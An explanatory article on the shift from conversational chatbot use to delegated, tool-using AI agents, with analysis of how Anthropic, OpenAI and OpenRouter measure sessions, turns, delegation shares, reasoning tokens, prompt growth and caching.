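# The Shift from Conversational Help to Delegated, Tool-Using AI Work

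## What a delegated session is and how it is counted

In delegated AI work, a person hands a task to an AI system, which works through it in many steps with little or no further input. The practice grew out of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These products run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text in reply to a request. For the first few years, most people used them by asking a question, reading the answer and asking another. Since late 2024, the companies have increasingly put these models inside software that can search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages, so a person can ask for finished work and come back when it is done.

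According to a 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, much of this change happened within a single year. Twelve months earlier, most use of Claude was conversation, and sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks. Across ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work, the median conversation that produces a blog post or an article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces the same kind of output from similar requests contains one human prompt. The person writes once and judges the result, rather than reading 13 replies with a chance to change course after each one. The comparison probably understates the gap between chat and agents, because Anthropic pools the chat figures with those for Cowork, which is itself an agent.

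### The agent loop

Between the single prompt and the result, the software runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code works in much the same way. The loop alternates between the model, which can only read and write text, and the program around it, which developers call a harness and which does everything else.

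In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a programmer types a request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. A test is a short program that checks whether another program behaves as it should. The harness builds a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. The prompt contains the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and, in Codex, rules about when to ask the person before running a command. The system splits this text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the model generates new tokens in response.

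Many current models begin by generating reasoning tokens to work through the problem before giving any visible output. The model then writes either a message to the person, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as a search, a file edit or a command. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

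In Anthropic's example, the first tool call runs the tests, and three fail. With that result in the prompt, the model requests the contents of the program file and the test file. On the third pass, it edits the program and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth output contains no tool call, only a short message that the bug is gone, and the loop stops. Nobody scripted this sequence in advance. If the tests had failed again after the edit, the loop could have run a few more times.

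Four passes is a short run. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the person. A run can also stop without success if the model closes with a question, the person interrupts, or the run reaches a developer's limit on passes or cost. The harness can also pause to ask for approval before a tool call, unless the person has turned on auto-approve. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

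The final message is often the smallest part of what a run produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has written or changed on the person's machine. Someone who reads only the closing message sees just the agent's summary of its own work, whereas a chat reply contains everything the model delivered.

### Turn, session and agent

A turn is everything the model does between one human message and the point where it stops. Bolin uses the word in this sense, and so does Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code. Anthropic's developer documentation uses it for a single pass through the same loop. The repair of the tests is therefore one turn by the glossary's definition and four by the developer documentation's, and if a developer set a limit of two turns in the latter sense, the run would end before the edit. Figures for "turns per session" from two products,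 or even from two pages by one company, may not be comparable. The wider meaning suits questions about delegation because counting turns that way shows how often a person steps in.

A session, called a thread in Codex and usually a conversation in chat products, is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. In Claude Code, a person can resume an old session or start a new one with a short command, so two people who do identical work may have different numbers of sessions, depending on which they usually do.

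"Agent" is the least precisely defined of these terms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found no agreed definition and adopted one that could be applied to data, which is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities of how people use Codex, treats a system as more or less agentic depending on how far it can act on a user's behalf. Both definitions describe the system, while delegation describes what the person does with it, so someone can use an agentic system without delegating work to it.

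### From reasoning models to general work agents

Chat products had tools before they had reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began experimenting with plugins for web browsing and running Python code in March 2023, and offered the code tool to all Plus subscribers that July. The model could look something up or calculate something before the conversation continued.

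OpenAI next introduced a reasoning model, o1, which it previewed in September 2024 and released in an expanded version on 5 December. Metz (2024) reported the December release, together with a new $200-a-month plan, in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) calls o1 the first widely adopted reasoning model and dates the shift from single-pass answers to multi-step deliberation from its December release. o1 was still a chat model, but people had begun to wait for its answers. OpenAI warned that answers in o1 pro mode, its most demanding mode, would take longer, and added a progress bar and a notification for anyone who had switched to another conversation.

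The first of the new coding agents ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, wrote that day that it could read and modify files and execute commands, so it could both write and test code. OpenAI followed in April with the first version of Codex, which Johnston and colleagues note was limited in scope and worked only from the command line. On 16 April, OpenAI also released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, typically in under a minute.

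Cloud agents moved the work off the person's computer. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), dated 16 May, announced a research preview of an agent that could work on many tasks in parallel. The name Codex now covers both this product and the terminal one, which makes older statistics easy to misread. In *OpenAI Codex*, Willison (2025) explained that a person writes a prompt, the agent works in its own environment, and after about eight to ten minutes it returns a diff (a list of changes to the code). Meanwhile, the person can close the laptop or start another task.

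Programmers were the first large group to work this way. By February 2026 Anthropic was citing Cowork as a product that made agents more accessible, and on 9 July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that works across a person's files and connected apps to produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A week later the menu in OpenAI's desktop app separated Chat, for quick questions, from Work, for completing whole tasks. "Dots" followed on 29 September. These are always-on agents that have their own cloud computers and keep working toward a goal between conversations.

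The terms "turn" and "session" fit these last products poorly. Since August 2026, subscribers have been able to set ChatGPT Work to start a task whenever a certain kind of event occurs, such as the arrival of a new email. A turn is defined as what follows a human message, but no new message starts such a run, so the turn has no obvious beginning. An always-on agent may not have a session in any useful sense. Counts that begin from what people type will tend to miss this kind of work, even though it is a fairly pure form of delegation.

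### The unit of counting

Even for ordinary sessions, the delegated share of AI use depends heavily on what an analyst counts. Suppose that in one week a person holds ten chats and runs one agent session. Each chat contains four human messages and 500 tokens of output, and two of the chats run one web search each. The agent session contains two human messages, 45,000 tokens of output and 58 tool calls.

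| Unit (all figures invented) | Ten chats | One agent session | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human messages | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Sessions | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Output tokens | 5,000 | 45,000 | 90% |
| Tool calls | 2 | 58 | 97% |
| People who used an agent | n/a | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five figures are correct. Sessions show how often the person turned to an agent, and by that measure this person mostly chats. Output tokens show where the text came from, which matters to whoever pays for the computing. A count of people shows how far a habit has spread, but someone who tried an agent once counts the same as someone who runs five all day. Including input tokens would probably make the agent's share even larger, because the harness sends the accumulated history back to the model on every pass.

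Suppose a colleague generates 5,000 output tokens that same week, all in chat. The average of the two people's agent shares is 45%, halfway between 90% and zero, but the agent accounts for 45,000 of their combined 55,000 tokens, or 82%. Averages over people describe the typical user, while pooled totals mostly describe heavy users. Johnston and colleagues publish both kinds of figure, and theirs differ in the same way. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT and Codex users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet it produced 16.5% of that group's output tokens.

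Researchers often count whatever units their records allow. Aubakirova and colleagues work with 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, which passes requests from many applications to many companies' models. Anthropic could count sessions in a study of Claude Code, about 400,000 from some 235,000 people, because it runs the product and can see entire sessions. It has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions when other firms build its models into their own software. Its study of autonomy therefore sampled nearly a million individual tool calls, a method that Anthropic warns gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps.

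Token counts produce the most dramatic numbers, but they are only loosely related to the amount of work done. In the Economic Index, Anthropic found that conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations generally use more tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use roughly a twentieth as many tokens. An agent also uses many tokens when it goes down a wrong path and has to back out.

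### Tool use without delegation

Tool calls are easy to log, but they are a poor marker of delegation. Johnston and colleagues checked one week in June 2026 and found that 60.3% of turns in Codex, an agent, called at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, a chatbot. The difference is in the expected direction, but a count based on tool calls would still leave out about four in ten agent turns and include more than a fifth of chatbot turns.

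Neither figure is surprising given how people ordinarily use these tools. A chatbot may run a search before answering a question about tomorrow's trains, but the person has only looked something up. A coding agent asked why a function exists may answer from what is already in the session, without calling a tool. Even when an agent does call a tool, the call can be trivial. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the question "what files are here?" leads to one or two calls and then an answer.

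Tool use is not a reliable sign of delegation. A person who pastes a contract into a chat window, asks for a translation and takes the result has delegated the whole job, even if the model used no tools. A programmer who approves every command an agent proposes, reads each change and corrects the agent's course is collaborating, however many tool calls the agent makes. The two cases differ in how much the person contributes between the request and the result, which an analyst can see only by looking at the exchange itself. The product's name is a weaker guide than it used to be, because since October 2026 the most powerful model in ChatGPT's Chat tab has been able to set several agents to work in parallel on a single request.

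## Delegation and collaboration in chat conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index is an attempt to measure how much the person contributes between making a request and getting the result. The first edition covered conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Since then, the company has used a Claude model to classify samples of anonymised conversations by how the person and the model shared the work.

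### Five types of interaction

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides chat conversations into five types of interaction and classifies each as either automation or augmentation.

| Type | What happens | Example | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The person gives a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth | A person asks for a translation of a document and takes the result | Automation |
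| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the person gives feedback as needed | A person asks Claude to edit an email, then to make it more casual | Automation |
| Task iteration | The person and Claude work on the task together | A person builds a cover letter with Claude, adding some lines and rejecting others | Augmentation |
| Learning | The person asks for information or an explanation | A person asks why bond prices fall when interest rates rise | Augmentation |
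| Validation | The person asks for feedback on their own work | A person pastes in a finished essay and asks where the argument is weak | Augmentation |

The translation and the email are Anthropic's examples, and the other three are illustrations. A model sorts the conversations, so the results depend on how it classifies borderline cases, and feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone is in a feedback loop, but if they also suggest a new opening and ask Claude to work it in, the conversation is probably task iteration. The two conversations are similar, but the first counts as automation and the second as augmentation.

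Automation and augmentation don't correspond exactly to delegation and collaboration. A feedback loop counts as automation even if the person steers it throughout with a dozen corrections, while a single factual question counts as augmentation even if the conversation ends with Claude's first answer. Of these figures, the directive share is the closest measure of delegation.

### The rise and fall of directive use

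Anthropic (2026) reported in its January 2026 edition that directive conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, rose from 27% of the sample in January 2025 to 39% in August and then fell to 32% in November. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, to 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

| Sample | Directive | Feedback loop | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
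| January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | – | – | about 43–44% | 53% |

The feedback-loop column is the automation figure minus the directive figure. The February automation figure is based on the assumption that 3% or 4% of conversations fit neither heading, as in the earlier samples.

Automation exceeded augmentation for the first time in the August sample. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that people had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, and said that a changing user base might also have contributed. Changes in coding use gave some support to the first explanation, as creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of usage while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

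Part of the rise and fall in directive use was offset by feedback loops, which also count as automation. Between January and August, the directive share rose 12 points while feedback loops fell about four, so augmentation declined less than the directive figure alone suggests. By November, directive use had fallen seven points and feedback loops had regained about three. Much of that movement could come from whether people accept Claude's first attempt or correct it once or twice.

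Anthropic had also changed the classifier, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous edition to Claude Sonnet 4 for the August conversations. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with the older model, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose across a wide range of occupations, so the new classifier did not create the increase. But with the older model, automation had gained four points since January instead of eight, and augmentation was probably still more common than automation.

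Automation fell four points between August and November, which left it four points above its January level. Anthropic concluded in January 2026 that the underlying trend was still toward automation and that the August data had overstated its speed. That may be right, but two versions of Claude also differed by four points on identical conversations, so the trend in chat is weak evidence in either direction.

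Automation is much more common in traffic through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Appel and colleagues put its share of API traffic at 77% in August 2025, compared with about half on Claude.ai. A business that has Claude summarise thousands of invoices usually writes the instructions in advance, and nobody is there to reply to Claude.

### Explanations for the fall after August

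Anthropic suggested that new features had encouraged closer collaboration. Between August and November, Claude.ai gained file creation, a persistent memory and Skills, which let people customise workflows. The timing fits, but it is less clear why these features would increase collaboration rather than delegation. Someone who can get a finished spreadsheet from Claude has more reason to hand over the whole job than someone who has to copy text out of a chat window. Memory also shortens conversations by sparing people some explanations. Anthropic had also linked product improvements to the earlier rise in delegation, so such improvements would have to explain both that rise and the later move towards collaboration. Comparing people who used the new features with people who did not would test the explanation much better than the dates do.

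A change in the mix of tasks explains less than half of the seven-point fall in the directive share. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of which involve coding, fell from 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August to 34% in November. Even if every coding conversation in that lost share had been directive and none of the conversations that replaced them were, the directive share would have fallen by only about three points. Anthropic also found a broad shift toward augmentation across occupational groups, which a change in the groups' relative sizes would not produce.

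A change in the mix of users is harder to exclude, because different people can work on the same task with Claude differently. Students returning after the summer may have contributed, since educational tasks rose to 15% of conversations in November. But students who wanted explanations would have added mainly to learning, and Anthropic found that most of the increase came from task iteration. An influx of beginners would have raised the share of directive conversations rather than lowered it, since newer users were more directive than long-standing ones in the February 2026 data.

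In its March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributed some of this to winter holidays and a wave of more casual users. Augmentation changed by only one percentage point. The effects of different groups may have cancelled out, but since this large change in what people used Claude for had so little effect, a smaller one seems unlikely to have driven the fall in the autumn.

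### Coding leaves the chat window

Coding's move to other products may also have affected the chat figures. Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations peaked at about 40% in March 2025 and was 35% in February 2026. Its share of API traffic rose from 44% in August 2025 to 46% in November and continued to grow. By February, Claude Code made up a large part of the API traffic that Anthropic sampled. The company says coding is migrating from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows.

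The size of this migration is uncertain. Anthropic states that the coding share on Claude.ai fell by 18% between August and February, but a drop from 37% to 35% is only about 5%. The share can also fall while programmers chat as much as before, if new users ask about other things, such as recipes or sports results. The simultaneous rise in coding on the API makes migration the more convincing explanation, though neither sample follows the same people from one product to the other.

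When tasks move from chat to a coding agent, the directive share in chat can rise or fall. For example, if 40 of 100 chat tasks are directive and 20 of those move to the agent, the directive share in chat falls from 40% to 25%, although people delegate as much as before. If 20 collaborative tasks move instead and the agent does them alone, the share rises to 50%, and the number of delegated tasks across chat and the agent rises from 40 to 60.

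If Anthropic is right that the coding that left chat was collaborative, its departure should have raised the directive share there. The timing doesn't fit either. Coding's share fell by nearly three points between March and August, while directive use was growing, and by about three more between August and November, while directive use was shrinking. Migration matters a great deal for the total amount of delegation, but it doesn't explain the fall in directive use in chat well. Measurement noise, perhaps combined with the effect of the new features, explains that fall at least as well as any change in what people wanted from Claude.

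Measured automation in the API data fell sharply in February 2026, while coding agents were taking up more of the traffic. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's method labels as separate tasks. Later calls also include the run's history, which a classifier could mistake for back-and-forth with a person. If so, growth in delegation can lower the measured automation share, which makes the share an unreliable guide to how much work is delegated.

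### The break in June 2026

Anthropic changed its method in June 2026 to handle long agent sessions. It now samples some conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition used a seven-day sample. It also groups chat conversations with those in Cowork, and has added a classifier that sorts what a conversation produces into more than 30 categories, such as explanations, reports and apps.

Daily sampling is clearly better than sampling a single week, because any one week can be unusual. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample accounts for weekends, but deadlines, school terms or product launches can still skew it. The much-discussed reversal between August and November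 2025 comes from comparing two such samples.

Because the new figures combine chat with Cowork, an agent, the directive share would probably rise as Cowork grows, even if nobody changed how they used chat. A reader comparing these figures with the older Claude.ai ones could therefore mistake Cowork's growth for a change in how people use chat.

Anthropic still defines automation as directive conversations plus feedback loops, but it now uses the measure to compare people who delegate a lot with people who delegate little. It sampled up to 20 sessions each from about 9,700 survey respondents across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, and calculated each person's automation share. Averages of these shares exclude anyone with fewer than five sessions and depend on who chose to answer the survey, so they cannot serve as the next point in the series.

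The comparable chat series currently ends in February. Anthropic could continue it, but would need to separate chat from Cowork again and then run the old and new methods on the same conversations for a while, much as Appel and colleagues did with the two classifiers. Anthropic's index page lists its latest update as 26 June 2026.

### Asking, doing and expressing on ChatGPT

OpenAI classifies individual messages, not whole conversations. A model reads a person's latest message, with the earlier ones as context, and gives it one of three labels. "Asking" means seeking information or advice. "Doing" means requesting output that the chatbot will mostly create, such as a report or code. "Expressing" covers messages that do neither, such as a remark about how someone feels. OpenAI's published instructions include a question about last year's inflation rate as an example of asking and a request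 to make an email more formal as an example of doing.

OpenAI's economists first used these instructions in research published in 2025. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the economists labelled 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Doing made up 56% of messages about work. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* gives a different split from the same research: 52% asking, 35% doing and 14% expressing. The figures probably differ because one set averages the whole period and the other describes its end.

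A lower share for doing does not necessarily mean that people became less willing to hand tasks over. The technology site Gizmodo notes that work fell from about 47% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Suppose that doing accounts for 56% of work messages throughout, and half that share, 28%, of messages outside work. The growing share of non-work messages would then be enough to reduce doing from 41% of all messages to 36%.

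Doing is also a much looser category than delegation. If a person asks ChatGPT for a report and then sends 12 requests to shorten, expand or reword it, OpenAI's classifier would probably label all 13 messages as doing. Anthropic's would classify the whole conversation once, as task iteration or a feedback loop. If the person had accepted the first version, there would be only one doing message. The share of doing messages can therefore rise with closer supervision and fall when the first draft is good.

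In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a regular public release of figures on ChatGPT use. OpenAI runs classifiers on a sample of 100,000 messages a month, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the record to September 2026. The release covers only personal plans, so it leaves out company accounts and Codex.

The August update, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), presents the figures as evidence that AI is moving from answers to action, but its main comparison is between use at work and use outside it. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. This difference within the same period does not show that anyone has moved from asking to doing.

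People still use ChatGPT to seek information. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* in October that information seeking accounted for one in five consumer messages, about as many as writing. This figure understates how much asking people do, because OpenAI counts how-to advice and tutoring under a separate topic, practical guidance.

Comparing ChatGPT directly with Claude.ai is risky even where the categories seem to match. Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Gizmodo's account of the 2025 research, while computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Codex is likely drawing technical work toward coding agents. If so, OpenAI's figures on individual use omit some of the most heavily delegated work done with its models.

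### What a chat log leaves out

Chat records are good evidence of how people divide a particular task with a model in a chat. For example, they can show that requests to create or draft something tend to be directive, while editing and revising tend to take several rounds. With a stable classifier and enough sampling, they could also show whether that division is changing.

Chat transcripts are better evidence of what happens in a conversation than of what the person does next. One person may take a draft from a directive conversation and spend an hour rewriting it in a word processor, while another may dislike the first answer and give up. Both conversations contain one request and one reply, and a classifier could label either as a cleanly delegated task.

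The total amount of delegation is even harder to measure from chat logs, because chat and delegation can grow together. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more ChatGPT messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start, but they could also have been running agents over the same months. Anthropic found that two kinds of automated workflow at least doubled their shares of its API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. One drafts sales emails and researches potential customers, and the other monitors markets and proposes investments. Such work can run without adding messages to a chat log, so the directive share on Claude.ai could stay steady however much of it there was.

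## Reasoning tokens, prompt length and tool calls in router traffic

Automated work that never appears in a chat log can still pass through a router such as OpenRouter, which offered more than 300 models in late 2025 and records each request it forwards. Aubakirova and colleagues used these records to look for signs that AI use was moving from single answers to multi-step work.

### What a router records

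Each record includes the time, the model, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the completion (the model's output), and whether the model called a tool. The researchers had billions of these records, and most of their analysis covers the 13 months to November 2025. They could measure these features precisely, but they had no access to the text of any prompt or reply, so they could not see what anyone had asked for.

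The researchers identified subject matter from labels that OpenRouter produces separately. The company runs about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google service that sorts text by topic, and the researchers grouped those topics into broad categories such as programming, roleplay and translation. The sample includes only users who agree to share data in return for a discount, so it probably overrepresents people who watch their costs.

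The Google service reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a chat, that often covers the whole question. A coding agent's prompt can open with a long set of standing instructions from the harness, and the person's request may come much later. If those instructions mention code, the service could label a session as programming even when the person is using the agent to write a blog post.

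### Reasoning models and reasoning tokens

Reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by November. This share includes every token in requests to these models, even those in the prompt. People who summarise the study often mistake it for the share of reasoning tokens.

Suppose someone sends a 10,000-token report to a reasoning model, which generates 300 reasoning tokens and then a 100-token answer. All 10,400 tokens count towards the reasoning models' share, but only 300 of them, about 3%, are reasoning tokens.

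In late 2025 the average request in the study had more than 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 completion tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues count reasoning tokens as part of the completion, so reasoning made up at most about 6% of all tokens. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), output and reasoning together made up only around 1% of the tokens that agents used in September 2026, compared with around 12% for people.

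The growing use of reasoning models is weak evidence of delegation, because companies were also replacing older models with reasoning ones. The researchers credit both the release of models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and users' demand for multi-step work, but they cannot separate the two with their records. If an application switched to a newer model, a person who asked it the same kinds of questions all year would still have been counted as moving to a reasoning model.

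### Longer prompts and the part played by programming

The other measures in the study also rose, and programming accounts for much of the growth in prompts.

| Measure | Change | Programming's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens handled by reasoning models | Negligible to over 50% during 2025 | No breakdown, but the leading model in late 2025, Grok Code Fast 1, was built for coding |
| Average prompt | About 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens | The main driver, with many requests above 20,000 tokens |
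| Average completion | About 150 to 400 tokens | No breakdown |
| Average sequence length (prompt plus completion) | Under 2,000 to over 5,400 tokens | Programming prompts are 3–4 times as long as general ones |
| Share of tokens in requests that end in a tool call | Rose through 2025 | No breakdown |

These averages are approximate. The average for prompts alone is higher than the one for prompts and completions together, so the two must cover different dates or use different methods. The study also gives two different periods for the growth in prompts, the past year and since early 2024. Still, prompts grew by about 4,500 tokens and completions by about 250, so nearly all of the added text was input.

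According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming grew from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. The first figure is less reliable because OpenRouter only began labelling topics consistently in May. Most of the category analyses also exclude prompts that fit no main category, so programming's share of all traffic could be lower.

Programming prompts are much longer than others. If they are three to four times as long, they account for half of the tokens when they make up only 20–25% of requests. The average prompt can therefore grow because more of the traffic comes from programmers, even if no one writes longer instructions.

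### Why agent loops use so many prompt tokens

Because a model keeps no memory between calls, the harness resends the accumulated history on every pass, and the repeated text adds up quickly.

Suppose the first call sends a starting context of *c* tokens, and each step adds *d* tokens of model output and tool results. The second call sends *c* + *d* tokens, the third sends *c* + 2*d*, and the last of *n* calls sends *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Added together, the calls contain *n* copies of the starting context, plus *d* multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 and so on up to *n* − 1, which comes to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The total is:

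total prompt tokens = *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

If the context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 after each call, 20 calls use 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 prompt tokens. A single question with the same starting context uses 5,000.

| Calls | Total prompt tokens | Tokens sent for the first time | Repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 5 | 35,000 | 9,000 | 74% |
| 20 | 290,000 | 24,000 | 92% |
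| 40 | 980,000 | 44,000 | 96% |

In every row, the person may have typed only one message. Doubling the agent's calls from 20 to 40 more than triples the prompt tokens, so token totals can grow much faster than the amount of work people hand over.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of how agents load the computers that run models, also finds that total input grows with the square of the number of calls. *Inside the Trap* (2026) uses the same formula in its tests of such computers, with a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and 650 more at each step. Real runs can use less input than the formula predicts, because some harnesses summarise or delete old material when a prompt gets too long, and some divide a job among several agents with shorter histories.

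Chatbots resend earlier text too. *CacheRoute* (2026) describes a workload modelled on operating records from a service for conversational assistants, such as customer-support chatbots. Its prompts average about 1,200 tokens, 90% of which come before the current turn. A high share of repeated text therefore does not reliably indicate an agent. Total prompt length distinguishes agents from chatbots better, because a support chat rarely accumulates dozens of files and test results.

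### What caching changes

Providers avoid much of the repeated computation through prefix caching. After a model processes a prompt, the provider stores the intermediate results. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can reuse those results and process only the tokens that follow. In the tests in *Inside the Trap*, a successful match almost always left only 551 tokens to process, even though the full prompt reached 14,350 tokens by the twentieth call.

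Caching greatly reduces the bill. OpenRouter lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. At those prices, the prompts in the 20-call example would cost 58 cents without caching. With perfect caching, the model would process 24,000 tokens at full price and read 266,000 from the cache, which would cost about 10 cents in total. The single question costs one cent, so the cached run costs about ten times as much, even though it uses 58 times as many prompt tokens.

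Caching does not change the token count, because cached tokens are still part of the prompt and still appear in OpenRouter's totals. Long runs also remain disproportionately expensive, since even with perfect caching, doubling a run from 20 to 40 calls would multiply the cost of its prompts by about 2.7. The stored results take up memory, and Downing (2026) warns in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that demand for cache storage could worsen an existing memory shortage.

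These savings depend on an exact match from the start of the prompt. In *CacheRoute*'s chatbot workload, the application inserts a block of examples that changes often enough to break the match in 67% of consecutive pairs of requests. Some providers also charge extra to put text into the cache, a charge that OpenRouter leaves out of its cost example.

Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, measured one run of an agent that plans software work. The run used about 9.9 million tokens, of which 8.7 million were read from the cache and only about 30,000 were output. Writing text to the cache accounted for about 61% of the cost, more than reading it back did. This is one run of one developer's system, but it shows that a raw token total can be a poor measure of both a job's cost and the amount of text it produces.

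On OpenRouter, cached text rose from about 60% of agents' tokens in January 2026 to just under 90% in September. Sources report different shares partly because they calculate the average differently. 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that one widely quoted figure, nearly 70%, is the average across agents' requests, while another, over 85%, is the share of all their tokens. The second figure gives more weight to the longest requests, which tend to contain the most repeated text.

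### The share of requests that end in a tool call

Each record also includes a finish reason, which is listed as a tool call if the model stopped generating in order to request a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues divide the tokens in all such requests by total tokens. The result is a share of tokens, though it is easy to mistake for a share of requests.

Suppose an application handles 20 single questions, each with a 5,000-token prompt, and one agent run that makes 20 requests to the model. The first 19 requests in the run end in a tool call, and the last ends in a message to the person. Then 19 of the 40 requests (48%) end in a tool call, and they contain 266,000 of the 390,000 prompt tokens (68%), but only one of the person's 21 messages started an agent.

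SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents* reports that, among requests to Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, the share ending in a tool call rose from under 5% to over 25% in 12 months. This is good evidence that intermediate steps make up more of the traffic. It does not mean that people delegated five times as many tasks, because a longer run produces more tool calls from the same instruction. The figure also can't be compared with the share of Codex or ChatGPT turns that use a tool, because it counts requests, and one turn can contain many requests.

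Programming probably accounted for a large part of the increase in tool calls, though the 2025 study does not report its share. Programming and technology together made up more than 80% of the tokens sent to Claude, and Claude models were among the main ones that developers supplied with tools.

### Agentic keys in 2026

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. The total is 25 times the previous year's, and the average request contains about 15,000 tokens, more than twice the average in the 2025 study.

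The company now also estimates how much of this traffic comes from agents. Each month, it scores the behaviour of each API key, the code that identifies a customer's account or application, from 0 to 1 using seven signals. These include how often the key's requests lead to tool calls and how quickly one request follows another. It classes keys that score at least 0.5 as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed.

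| October 2026 | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median time between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

OpenRouter uses tool calls and the time between requests to sort the keys into two groups, so the groups are bound to differ on both. The 24-fold gap in tokens per request is more informative, because length is not among the signals the company names. The formula also suggests the gap is plausible. If each of the 112 turns is one request, a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step would give an average prompt of 60,500 tokens. "Turn" would then mean one pass through the loop, and a few human messages could produce 112 turns.

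According to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), the agentic share of tokens was 76% in October, up from 8% a year earlier. OpenRouter puts the share at 19% in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. That November, agentic keys accounted for 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Their share of tokens was higher than their share of requests entirely because their requests used more tokens on average.

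These results contradict Aubakirova and colleagues' conclusion in December 2025 that the median request was already part of an agent-like loop. Even a year later, most requests came from keys that OpenRouter does not class as agentic. Their prediction that agents would soon account for most of the computing was much more accurate. Agentic keys overtook human ones in tokens in the first week of February 2026.

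Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold, but paid spending grew only 8.4-fold because the average price per token fell by 84%. Cheaper models and better caching both contributed to that fall, and they also make it easier to leave an agent running.

### Whose traffic OpenRouter carries

OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, estimates that it handles about 1% of the world's AI inference, according to 新智元. That 1% is not a random sample, because a router mainly appeals to developers who want to compare models or switch between them. It excludes the use of ChatGPT and Claude through their own apps. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that company systems and models that people run on their own machines are also largely missing.

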